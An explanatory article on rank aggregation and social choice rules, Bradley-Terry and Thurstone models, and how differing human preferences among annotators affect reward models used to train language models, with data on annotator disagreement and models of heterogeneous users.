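# Heterogeneous Human Preferences and Rank Aggregation: When One Consensus Ranking Misrepresents a Population of Users

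## What is a consensus ranking, and how is one computed?

Rank aggregation means combining many people's rankings, or their choices between pairs of things, into a single ranking. Election officials do it when voters rank candidates. Search engineers do it when several indexes order the same web pages differently, and AI developers do it, less visibly, when they train a language model on people's judgments of its answers. It is part of social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. The subject dates to an argument between Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet in eighteenth-century France, and psychologists and statisticians took it up again in the twentieth century.

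The resulting ranking is called the consensus ranking, even though nobody has to agree with it. How well it represents people depends largely on why they disagreed. If they were all trying to judge the same thing and some of them made mistakes, pooling their answers helps cancel the mistakes. But if their preferences are heterogeneous, meaning that they want different things, one ranking can suit some of them well and others very badly.

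### Rankings and pairs

Here, a user is anyone whose preferences go into the ranking or who is affected by the result. An alternative is anything that users rank. A ranking orders the alternatives from best to worst. It must order every pair of alternatives, and it must be transitive, meaning that if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.

A pairwise comparison requires less of the user, who sees two alternatives and picks one. Every ranking implies a comparison for each pair of alternatives (three for three alternatives, 45 for ten), but people can also make comparisons one at a time without producing a full ranking. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, point out that comparing comes more naturally to people than rating and gives more consistent results, partly because it needs no arbitrary scale. Clicks and purchases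 can also serve as comparisons, without anyone asking users a question.

The pooled win rate of A over B is the share of all comparisons between A and B that A wins, regardless of which user made them. If it exceeds one half, A wins the majority contest against B. The swap distance between two rankings, also called the Kendall tau distance, is the number of pairs of alternatives that they order differently. It is 0 for identical rankings and, with three alternatives, reaches its maximum of 3 when one ranking is the reverse of the other.

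Now suppose 100 users rank three alternatives. Sixty rank them A, B, C, and the other forty rank them C, B, A. In pairwise comparisons, A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, each by 60 to 40.

### Three ways to count

The Borda rule gives each alternative points for its position in each user's ranking. With three alternatives, a user's first choice earns two points, the second one, and the last none. With m alternatives, the first choice earns m − 1 points and each later place earns one point fewer. An alternative's total equals the number of times users rank it above another alternative. Dividing this total by the number of users and by the number of other alternatives therefore gives the alternative's average win rate, which is its Borda score.

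Under the Copeland rule, an alternative gains a point for every majority contest it wins and loses a point for every one it loses. The margin does not affect the score, so a 51 to 49 win counts as much as a 99 to 1 win.

| Alternative | Pooled win rates | Borda points | Borda score | Copeland points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% over B, 60% over C | 120 | 60% | +2 |
| B | 40% over A, 60% over C | 100 | 50% | 0 |
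| C | 40% over A, 40% over B | 80 | 40% | −2 |

The Kemeny rule scores every possible ranking by adding up its swap distances to all the users' rankings. The Kemeny ranking is the one with the smallest total. In the example, the ranking A, B, C is at distance 0 from 60 users and distance 3 from 40, for a total of 120. The ranking B, A, C is one swap away from the 60 and two swaps away from the 40, for a total of 140. The ranking A, C, B also has a total of 140. The totals are 160 for both B, C, A and C, A, B, and 180 for C, B, A. The Kemeny ranking is therefore A, B, C.

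Three alternatives have only six possible rankings, so checking them all is easy, but ten alternatives have more than 3.6 million. Finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard even with four users, so no known method is fast in every case as the number of alternatives grows. Computing Borda or Copeland points takes only simple addition.

All three rules return A, B, C here, which matches the ranking of 60 users and reverses the ranking of the other 40. The consensus ranking doesn't show this disagreement, since the rules would also return A, B, C if all 100 users had chosen that ranking.

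The three rules can produce different rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example from Condorcet's work, with 81 voters and three candidates. Candidate A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21, which makes A the Condorcet winner, the candidate who wins a majority against each of the others. Copeland and Kemeny both put A first. But B beats C by 69 to 12, and that large margin gives B 109 Borda points to A's 101, so Borda puts B first.

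Whether A or B should win is still disputed. Condorcet's side favors A because A would beat any rival head-to-head. The mathematician Donald Saari, whose argument appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defends B by dividing the voters into groups. Thirty-three of the 81 fall into two balanced sets, in each of which every candidate comes first, second and last equally often. If their opinions cancel, the other 48 voters decide the result, and 28 of them prefer B to A while 20 prefer A to B. The two sides disagree about whether the size of a majority should matter and whether voters who balance one another out should affect the result.

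Majority preferences can also fail to produce an order. Suppose one user ranks A, B, C, a second ranks B, C, A, and a third ranks C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each user's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle. Whichever alternative is ranked first, two of the three users prefer some other alternative to it. With this even split, Borda and Copeland give all three alternatives the same points, and Kemeny leaves three rankings tied. When the majorities in a three-way cycle differ in size, the Kemeny ranking goes against the narrowest one. The economist Kenneth Arrow later proved a much more general result about the limits of ranking rules.

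### From counts to scores

Unlike the rules above, which start from the votes, statistical models start from an account of how a person chooses between alternatives. The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone published such an account in 1927, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. In modern notation, each alternative A has a true score s(A). A person comparing A and B perceives each true score plus some random noise, and picks whichever seems higher at that moment. The noise often changes the choice when the true scores are close, but rarely when they are far apart.

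The exact formula depends on the kind of noise. In the simplest version of Thurstone's model, Case V, the noise follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with the same spread for every alternative. The chance of choosing A over B is then

P(A over B) = Φ( (s(A) − s(B)) / √2 ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The √2 appears because each choice involves two separate draws of noise, one for each alternative.

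The Bradley-Terry model replaces the normal curve with a logistic one:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B)))).

Equal scores give a chance of 50%. A gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. The chance depends only on the gap, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it. Jin and colleagues show that if the noise in Thurstone's model follows a Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve, the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021), which documents statistical software, describes the two models' estimates as nearly identical and prefers Bradley-Terry because it is easier to compute.

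According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023), Ernst Zermelo documented the Bradley-Terry model in 1928, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. Zermelo also gave a method for finding the maximum-likelihood scores, which are the scores that make the observed choices as probable as possible. Each alternative's strength is e raised to the power of its score, and every strength starts at 1. The method then replaces each alternative's strength with its number of wins divided by a sum over its opponents, in which each opponent contributes the number of comparisons between the two divided by the sum of their strengths. This update is repeated until the strengths settle. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) calls this procedure the historical workhorse for the model and studies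 a variant that may reach the answer with less computation.

For the 60/40 example, the first pass gives strengths of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8. The procedure settles at scores of about 0.27 for A, 0 for B and −0.27 for C, so the ranking is again A, B, C. The fit is not exact, because the model predicts that A is chosen over B 57% of the time and over C 63% of the time, while the pooled win rate is 60% in both cases. No set of scores could do better on every pair at once. If A is one step above B and B is one step above C, then A is two steps above C, and the model predicts a more lopsided result for the larger gap. But two camps with opposite rankings split 60 to 40 on every pair, however far apart the alternatives are.

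### Error or difference

Thurstone's law concerns one observer who judges the same pair many times. A 60% win rate for A then means that this person picks A in 60 of 100 judgments. In a population, the same rate can arise when 60 of 100 people always pick A and the other 40 never do. Any consensus ranking that depends only on pooled win rates will be the same in both cases.

*Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) describes two views of what the result of a vote means. In the first, some alternatives are better than others regardless of what anyone prefers, and votes are noisy estimates of how good each one is, so voting is a way to find the truth. In the second, preferences are idiosyncratic and don't reflect any underlying quality, so the purpose of voting is to reach a compromise that serves the group's combined welfare. *Optimal Voting Rules*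 (Young, 1995) traces the first view to Condorcet and associates the second with Arrow and the modern theory that followed him.

If users disagree only because some of them make mistakes, the majority's choice is evidence of which alternative is correct. Condorcet's jury theorem applies to a choice between two alternatives, one of which is correct. If each user is more likely than not to pick the correct one, and their mistakes are independent, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows. When each user is right 60% of the time, a majority of 101 users is right about 98% of the time. At the same accuracy, a split of 60 votes to 40 is stronger evidence than it looks, because it is about 3,300 times more probable when the majority's choice is correct than when the minority's is.

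Condorcet extended this idea to rankings by supposing that a voter orders each pair correctly with some fixed probability above one half. As Conitzer and Sandholm recount, he solved the cases of two and three candidates, and two centuries later Peyton Young found the general solution, which is the Kemeny rule. The swap totals therefore determine how probable each ranking is as an explanation of the votes. At 60% accuracy, each additional swap makes a ranking one third less probable. In the example, B, A, C needs 140 swaps and A, B, C needs 120, so B, A, C is about 3,300 times less probable.

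Other rules correspond to different assumptions about how voters err. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that the Borda rule, like every rule that gives points for position, finds the most probable answer under some pattern of independent mistakes. They also prove that some rules do not do this under any such pattern. If two groups of voters separately yield the same most probable ranking, their combined votes must yield it too, so a rule that sometimes changes its answer when two groups with the same result merge cannot be finding the most probable ranking. The Bucklin rule, which orders candidates by how far down the ballots one must count before each has majority support, sometimes changes its answer in this way.

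Under the error reading, the 40 users in the example were mistaken about the order and would agree with A, B, C if they knew the true one. That ranking therefore serves them as well as it serves everyone else.

None of this applies if the 40 simply want something else. The 120 swaps then count the pairs on which users do not get their way, rather than measuring how well a ranking explains the votes, and all 120 fall on the same 40 people. Collecting more votes does not help. With six million users on one side and four million on the other, the estimate of the majority's preference would be almost perfect, but four million people would still receive the reverse of what they asked for. The ranking B, A, C was hopeless as an estimate of the truth, but it is more reasonable as a compromise, since it puts the 60 users one swap from their own ranking and brings the 40 from three swaps down to two.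 Whether that is worth 20 more swaps in total is a question of fairness that no statistical method can settle.

The full rankings can sometimes show which reading is closer to the truth. Suppose 100 users had all tried to report the order A, B, C, with 60% accuracy on each pair and no cyclic answers. About 28 would have submitted A, B, C, around 19 each of the two rankings one swap away, about 13 each of the two rankings two swaps away, and only 8 the full reverse. In the example, 40 users submitted the full reverse and nobody submitted anything in between, which looks far more like two camps than error. Pooled win rates discard most of this information. Real users also tend to both differ in what they want and make mistakes about it.

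Thurstone's law can be applied to judgments that have no correct answer. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, also from 1927, Thurstone noted that it can measure psychological values even when their objective counterparts may not be measurable. Because the law does not include those counterparts, it offers no objective test of whether a judgment is correct. Its proportions are "not proportions of 'correct' judgments" and show only how often people judged alike. The mathematics works equally well for taste and for fact, so a good fit to the data does not establish that a true order exists.

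### Comparisons in AI training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies these tools to language models. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. A developer recruits annotators, who see a prompt with two candidate responses and pick the better one. The developer then fits a reward model, a learned function r that gives each response to a prompt a single score. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, with r in place of s. Training minimises the sum of log(1 + e^(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))) over all the comparisons, which is equivalent to maximum likelihood. Unlike the scores in an election, these scores must extend to responses that nobody has compared. Finally, the developer trains the policy, which is the set of probabilities with which the language model gives each possible response to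 a prompt. This training pushes the policy towards responses with high reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour.

The sum in the second step includes every comparison but doesn't identify who made it. Halpern and colleagues observe that this treats annotators as interchangeable, and conflicting choices as noise around a shared truth. That may do little harm on questions where people mostly agree. But suppose A, B and C are three responses to a question about religion or politics, with 60 annotators on one side and 40 on the other. Given enough comparisons and a flexible enough reward model, the rewards follow the order of the Borda scores, so A receives the highest and C the lowest. The policy then shifts towards A for everyone who asks, including people who share the view of the 40 and consider A the worst of the three. This shift can be large even if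 the vote was close. Halpern and colleagues note that when the penalty is weak, even a slight difference in reward can move a large share of the probability.

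## How much do the people who judge AI answers disagree?

The 60 to 40 split among annotators in the example above was hypothetical. To measure how often real annotators disagree, researchers need several people to judge the same responses, and many public datasets lack such judgments. HH, an early dataset of helpful and harmless responses, contains 169,352 comparisons by 115 annotators. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), it has only one annotator per prompt and doesn't show who made which choice. Since 2023, several research groups have released individual votes. These show frequent disagreement, but some of it may come from people who would answer differently if asked again.

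### How often annotators split

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual votes behind two datasets whose makers had released only combined results. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs of responses, rating one response slightly or significantly better or calling a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response in about 12,000 pairs for helpfulness, on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point gap between an annotator's two scores as a slight preference and any larger gap as a significant one.

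A pair of responses counted as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one annotator had more than a slight preference. By this count, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out many such cases because its makers removed pairs with high disagreement.

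These percentages tend to rise with the number of annotators, since each extra person is another chance for dissent. Researchers therefore also use measures that correct for chance. A common one is Cohen's kappa, which compares two annotators:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 when two raters agree perfectly and 0 when their agreement is no better than chance. Chance agreement is how often they would match if each kept their usual mix of answers but gave them at random. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, using a version that penalizes large gaps more heavily than small ones. Krippendorff's alpha has a similar scale but also works with more than two raters and with missing ratings.

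The amount of disagreement also depends on what counts as agreement. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), human judges compared research ideas from different AI systems and gave the same verdict in only 44% of cases. But they picked opposite winners in only 10%, so in most of the mismatches, one judge called a tie and the other picked a winner.

Some tasks produce almost no disagreement. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators rated 300 AI responses, and the average pairwise correlation between their ratings was 0.967. Correlations tend to be high when responses range from very bad to very good. Taste matters more when annotators choose between two decent responses.

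### What they disagree about

Three of the *Diverging Preferences* researchers read samples of diverging pairs and labeled the likely causes of the disagreement. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
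| Request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Refusal over safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal over the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |

By these figures, removing every pair with an ambiguous request or a faulty response would leave at least 66% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and 54% in HelpSteer2, or about 26% and 13% of all pairs. This rough estimate still includes careless votes. Almost any two responses differ in length or format, so a reader can find a plausible reason for a split even if one annotator clicked the wrong button.

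People agree much more about the importance of some qualities than of others. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who then talked with 21 language models and scored their responses. In the survey, participants rated the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. Alignment with values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26, so roughly a third of the ratings fell below 28 or above 80.

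The same people also described in their own words how an AI model should behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) classified these answers and found that 49% asked for truthfulness, while no other value reached 25%. People writing a few sentences leave out much that they care about, so the 49% is consistent with the high scores for factuality. Those who asked for truth meant different things by it. Some wanted expert consensus, some wanted to hear all sides, and some wanted unpopular views that they thought political correctness suppressed.

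People made opposing requests on two subjects. About 15% mentioned how human-like a model should seem. Of these, 57% wanted it to seem human, 33% did not, and the rest had mixed views. Another 11% mentioned restrictions on what a model may say, with 65% of them in favor and 23% against. Classifying such answers requires judgment, and two people who did so independently agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.49).

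People also disagree about whether an answer is safe. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, asked 123 people in the United States to rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. The researchers then removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 rated conversations safe just over 60% of the time, unsafe 33% of the time and unsure 6% of the time. The researchers still found many disagreements among these 104, which the totals alone do not show, since everyone might have rated the same third unsafe.

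The majority verdict of these raters also differed from that of safety experts on 34% of the conversations. In 30% of all conversations, the experts said unsafe and the majority said safe, while the reverse happened in 4%. Random slips would largely cancel out among 104 people, so the gap probably reflects different standards or knowledge. Aroyo and colleagues say they cannot yet fully separate sincere differences from rater error and poor task design.

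Datasets can also miss disagreement because the responses are too similar. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a person who tells a chatbot about a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but their choices can't reveal this if every reply is secular. In the researchers' tests, ordinary sets of four responses included one that reflected traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking a model to write four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%.

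The same researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in five countries. At least ten annotators judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so other researchers can study how much people disagree about responses to the same prompt.

### Would people repeat their own answers?

The rate at which annotators agree, like a pooled win rate, doesn't show whether they disagree because of error or because they have different preferences. If 60 of 100 annotators always choose response A and the other 40 always choose B, two of them picked at random agree about 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The rate is the same if every annotator is inconsistent and chooses A 60% of the time. Asking everyone a second time would distinguish the two cases, because annotators with fixed preferences would all repeat their answers, while only about 52%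 of the inconsistent ones would.

Most real groups probably fall somewhere in between. Let p be one annotator's chance of choosing A, and suppose that a person's two answers are independent. In a large group,

agreement with oneself − agreement with others = 2 × variance of p across annotators.

If everyone has the same p, the variance is zero and people agree with themselves no more often than with others. A large gap between the two rates means annotators have different preferences. Remembering their earlier answers can make people look more consistent than they are, and changing their minds can make them look less consistent.

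Researchers rarely collect repeated answers from the same annotator. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues reviewed research on natural language processing and found few reports of whether annotators agreed with themselves over time.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested how consistently people judge the same answers. Participants compared two responses to a query they had previously sent to ChatGPT. Only one response drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% when the first preference had been strong and 59% when it had been slight.

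People who pick the response they really prefer 80% of the time would agree with themselves at this 68% rate. Four such people with identical preferences would still split, with at least one dissenting, on 59% of pairs, or on about 49% at the rate for strong preferences. Both figures are higher than the 39% in MultiPref, so error alone could in principle produce that many splits. The comparison is loose, because the tasks differed and only ten people took the repeat test. But without repeated votes, the MultiPref figure does not show how many splits reflect lasting differences.

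Repeated ratings in other tasks have given mixed results. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored how subjective texts were, and their first scores were at most weakly correlated. When two of them rescored 250 texts, the correlation between their scores rose to 0.678. This was higher than either annotator's correlation with their own first scores, which suggests that much of the original disagreement was temporary.

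In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI responses were. They disagreed with each other more about meaning than about form, but their own ratings stayed stable when they saw the same pair again in reverse order after a substantial delay. Inattention probably doesn't explain their disagreement, since they gave identical responses the highest similarity score in 46 of 48 checks.

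Someone who believes a false claim may consistently prefer the response that repeats it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale examined 50 conversations from PRISM and found two in which the participant had chosen the response with the most factual errors.

Asking people for their reasons can help separate valid disagreement from error. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues had annotators explain their labels and then judge whether the explanations were valid. Labels with invalid reasons counted as errors. They tested this on a narrower task than judging AI answers, deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

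### Groups and individuals

Some of the disagreement is between demographic groups. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to gender-related prompts. On average, about three people rated each response on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. Men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did. For emotional awareness, Black participants gave ratings 44% higher than White participants, and conservatives gave ratings about 27% higher than liberals. These percentages come from an ordinal regression, so they are best read as differences in the odds of a higher rating.

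Ratings of the same response differed in 85.3% of cases, partly because the scale had five points and even a 4 and a 5 counted as different. Three people answering at random would differ 96% of the time.

People within the same demographic group also disagreed substantially. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity ratings ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. If group membership explained most of the disagreement, people within each group would agree much more closely. Some of the disagreement within groups may be error, since each person rated only five responses and alpha does not measure whether people would give the same ratings again.

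Nationality doesn't determine people's preferences either. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant chose among four responses to each of 20 everyday prompts. The main analysis placed people on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from security to self-expression. In every country, most people were near the middle, but substantial numbers favored each combination of values. This looks more like a broad spread than two camps. Some of the spread must be chance, because each person's position on a scale depended on only a handful of choices.

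In PRISM, the ranking of AI models changed with the people doing the rating. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Random samples of 100 people also produced noticeably different rankings, so part of these shifts may be sampling noise. Participants wrote their own prompts, which makes it harder to separate differences between people from differences between conversations. But preferences also differed when the prompts were nearly identical, as in one set of questions about whether God exists, which came from seven religious and seven non-religious participants.

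No model in PRISM suited everyone. In the US sample, even the most popular model was people's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three others.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also found modest group differences in what people asked for. Men were about 12 percentage points less likely than women to ask for friendliness and support, and people with graduate degrees were about 11 points more likely than others to ask for truthfulness. The researchers treat these results as exploratory because they had no hypotheses in advance and people might answer differently if asked directly.

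Group differences in ratings can carry over into models trained on them. Ali and colleagues trained seven language models on feedback from different groups using direct preference optimization, which trains a model directly on preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. Each group supplied the same number of ratings, and another AI model scored the results. Models trained on feedback from liberals scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on feedback from conservatives. The difference was about the same for feedback from White participants compared with Black participants. Models trained on feedback from women scored about 3.5 points lower on toxicity than those trained on feedback from men.

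How the researchers handled disagreement had a larger effect. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity scores by 0.242 compared with the original models. Averaging the ratings for each response reduced them by 0.229, taking the majority vote by 0.158, and using only responses with unanimous ratings by 0.039. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. The amount of data may also have mattered, since keeping every rating gives about three times as many ratings as keeping one per response, and few responses had unanimous ratings. But the amount of data cannot fully explain the result, because averaging also leaves one rating per response and did almost as well as keeping every rating.

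## How can differing users be modelled?

To model users who disagree, a statistician first has to decide how they can differ. They might share one ranking and differ only in how often they make errors, or they might each have their own ranking. This choice largely determines what a model implies about a minority, and the data often can't show which assumption is right.

Most ways of modelling differing users fall into four kinds. All four can use the Bradley-Terry model's logistic curve, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

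| Model | Chance that user i picks A over B | What users may differ in | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking, equal noise | σ(s(A) − s(B)) | Nothing except luck | Any lasting difference between users |
| One ranking, unequal accuracy | σ(γᵢ × (s(A) − s(B))) | How closely they follow the shared ranking | Honest users with a different order |
| Mixture of types | σ(uₕ(A) − uₕ(B)) for a user of type h | Which type they belong to | Lasting differences within a type |
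| Shared space | σ(xᵢ · (v(A) − v(B))) | Their position in the space | Tastes that need more dimensions than the space has |

### The 60/40 example under each model

Of the 100 users in the earlier example, 60 rank A, B, C and 40 rank C, B, A. If all users share one ranking and are equally noisy, the 40 must have erred on all three pairs, but the fitted Bradley-Terry scores predict that only about 7 users would do so.

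The equal-noise model also requires that if A beats B and B beats C in the pooled win rates, then A beats C by at least the larger of the two margins. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) call this assumption restrictive in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, since it fails whenever preferences form a cycle.

Jin and colleagues' unequal-accuracy model gives each user an accuracy parameter γ. If two alternatives' scores differ by 1, a user with γ = 3 picks the higher-scoring one 95% of the time, a user with γ = 0.5 does so 62% of the time, and a user with γ = 0 picks each alternative 50% of the time. In the example, the 60 get a very high γ. The best value for the 40 is 0 if γ can't be negative. Their answers then have no influence on the scores, and the model implies that they know nothing about the alternatives.

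Jin and colleagues also allow γ to be negative, for "adversarial" users who try to reverse the true ranking. The model then treats the 40 as highly accurate but adversarial. However, reversing the sign of every score and every γ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the adversarial group can't be identified from the data without a further assumption, such as that most users are honest.

An older method, CrowdBT, gives each user a fixed chance η of reporting a Bradley-Terry choice faithfully instead of reversing it:

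P(A over B) = η × σ(s(A) − s(B)) + (1 − η) × σ(s(B) − s(A)).

*RE-PO* (2025) applies the same idea to training language models. It too assumes a single correct preference, from which the 40 have departed.

A mixture model instead gives each type its own scores. If type h makes up a share ωₕ of the users, the pooled win rate of A over B is

Σₕ ωₕ × σ(uₕ(A) − uₕ(B)).

A model with two types of user, with shares of 60% and 40% and wide gaps between each type's scores, reproduces the 100 rankings. It treats the 40 users' rankings as preferences rather than errors, and it outputs a ranking for each type. A model with three types can also produce a Condorcet cycle, which no single set of scores can.

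Researchers usually fit mixtures with the expectation-maximization algorithm. It starts from a guess at each type's scores and computes the probability that each user belongs to each type. It then refits every type's scores, weighting users by those probabilities, and repeats the two steps until the results barely change. Different starting guesses can lead to different answers, so researchers often try several.

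In the shared-space model, each user and each alternative has a position described by a few numbers. A user's utility for an alternative is the dot product of their positions, found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. One dimension, representing a single issue, is enough for the example. If A is at 1, B at 0 and C at −1, users with positive positions rank A, B, C, and the 40 users on the other side of the issue, whose positions are negative, rank C, B, A.

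With one dimension, this is the same formula as the unequal-accuracy model if negative values are allowed and x and v replace γ and s. The two models give the same numbers and fit the data equally well, so the analyst has to decide whether a minus sign means that the 40 are saboteurs or people with the opposite taste.

Adding dimensions lets the model represent more kinds of user. Two dimensions are enough to produce all six rankings of three alternatives, and m − 1 dimensions allow any preferences over m alternatives. The model is therefore useful only if a few dimensions are enough. For 1,000 users and 50 alternatives, separate scores for every user require 49,000 numbers, while a two-dimensional space requires 2,100. The dimensions have no built-in meaning, because rotating or stretching the space and adjusting the positions to match leaves the utilities unchanged.

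A related model assigns each user an ideal point, and utility falls with distance from it. If A, B and C lie along a line in that order, users near B rank it first, but no user can rank it last.

These models suit populations that vary by degrees, like the one in the five-country survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues. Estimating someone's position requires several answers from that person. Modelers can also predict preferences from characteristics such as age or country, although Fang and colleagues say much of the statistical theory for this is still missing.

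### Could the data reveal the groups?

A good fit does not prove that the groups in a model exist, because other groups might fit equally well. Statisticians call a model identifiable if different parameter settings always give different probabilities for the data, ignoring settings that differ only in how the groups are labelled. If a model is not identifiable, researchers cannot tell some populations apart, however many more answers of the same kind they collect.

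Even on a single question, the split of answers doesn't determine how many users have a preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) considers anonymous users who must choose between two alternatives, A and B, and who toss a fair coin if they have no preference. By its formula, a 60 to 40 split in favour of A is compatible with anything from 0% to 80% of users having no preference. At 80%, the other 20% all prefer A, and half of the coin tosses add another 40%.

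Repeating the question separates lasting disagreement from chance but doesn't show how many people have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues prove that offering a "no preference" option does show this, though that option alone can't show how much of the disagreement lasts. In their simulations, a rule that used only anonymous forced choices did little better than random guessing at deciding whether to treat disagreement as noise, personalize or ask further questions.

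Asking about more pairs doesn't always help. Suppose 60% of users have scores s and the other 40% have exactly the opposite scores, −s. If d is the gap between two alternatives' scores, the pooled win rate is

0.6 × σ(d) + 0.4 × σ(−d) = 0.4 + 0.2 × σ(d).

If 20% of users have scores s and the other 80% are indifferent, the pooled win rate is 0.2 × σ(d) + 0.8 × 0.5. For every pair, this equals the win rate when 60% of users have scores s and 40% have the reverse ranking, so anonymous comparisons can't show whether 40% of users want the reverse ranking or nobody does.

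The ambiguity disappears if the dataset shows which answers came from the same person. In the example, 60 users answered all three pairs in line with the ranking A, B, C and 40 in line with C, B, A. If there had instead been 20 committed users and 80 coin-tossers, only about 30 would have answered in line with A, B, C and 10 in line with the reverse. About 20 would have contradicted themselves with cyclic answers.

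Unlinked comparisons can reveal more when the population isn't split into opposite camps. In *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied populations with exactly two types, each of which follows the Bradley-Terry model. They assumed that no two answers are linked, but that the pooled win rate for every pair is known exactly, as it would be with infinitely many answers. They proved that these win rates determine both types' scores and shares if there are at least five alternatives.

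Four alternatives are not enough because they give fewer pairs than unknowns. Only the gaps between scores matter, so each of the two types has three unknown scores, and the share of one type is also unknown. That makes seven unknowns but only six pairs. Five alternatives give ten pairs for nine unknowns.

The theorem establishes generic identifiability, which allows exceptions in a vanishingly small part of all possible settings. Two exactly opposite camps are one of these exceptions. Real camps are unlikely to be exact opposites, but if they come close, telling them apart from a committed minority among indifferent users could take an enormous number of answers. Zhang and colleagues left the case of more than two types open, and Fang and colleagues report that many such questions remain unsolved.

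### What rankings add

A ranking contains more information than separate comparisons because it links one user's opinions of several alternatives. The usual model for rankings is Plackett-Luce, which extends Bradley-Terry. Each alternative has a positive strength, and the strengths add up to 1. The user picks a first choice with probability equal to its strength, then keeps picking from the remaining alternatives with probability proportional to their strengths. If A, B and C have strengths of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the ranking A, B, C has probability 0.5 × 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.3.

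Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, assumed that every user ranks all m alternatives once, so comparisons are linked within a ranking but not across rankings. They proved that a mixture of k types is not identifiable if m is 2k − 1 or less. Two types are identifiable with four or more alternatives, but not with three.

Their proof includes a recipe for building different populations that produce identical rankings. For three alternatives, it gives this example:

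| Population | Share of users | Strength of A | Strength of B | Strength of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| First | 80% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Second | 70% | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Second | 30% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In both populations, A comes first in 52% of rankings, second in 29.3% and third in 18.7%, and B and C are equally likely to fill each of the other places. Each of the six rankings therefore has the same probability in both populations. But in the first population, a fifth of users like A least, while in the second, every user likes A best on average. Collecting one ranking per person cannot show whether the dissatisfied fifth exists.

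Two linked rankings per person could distinguish the two populations. A would come first both times for 29.6% of users in the first population and 30.4% in the second, a difference so small that detecting it would take many thousands of users.

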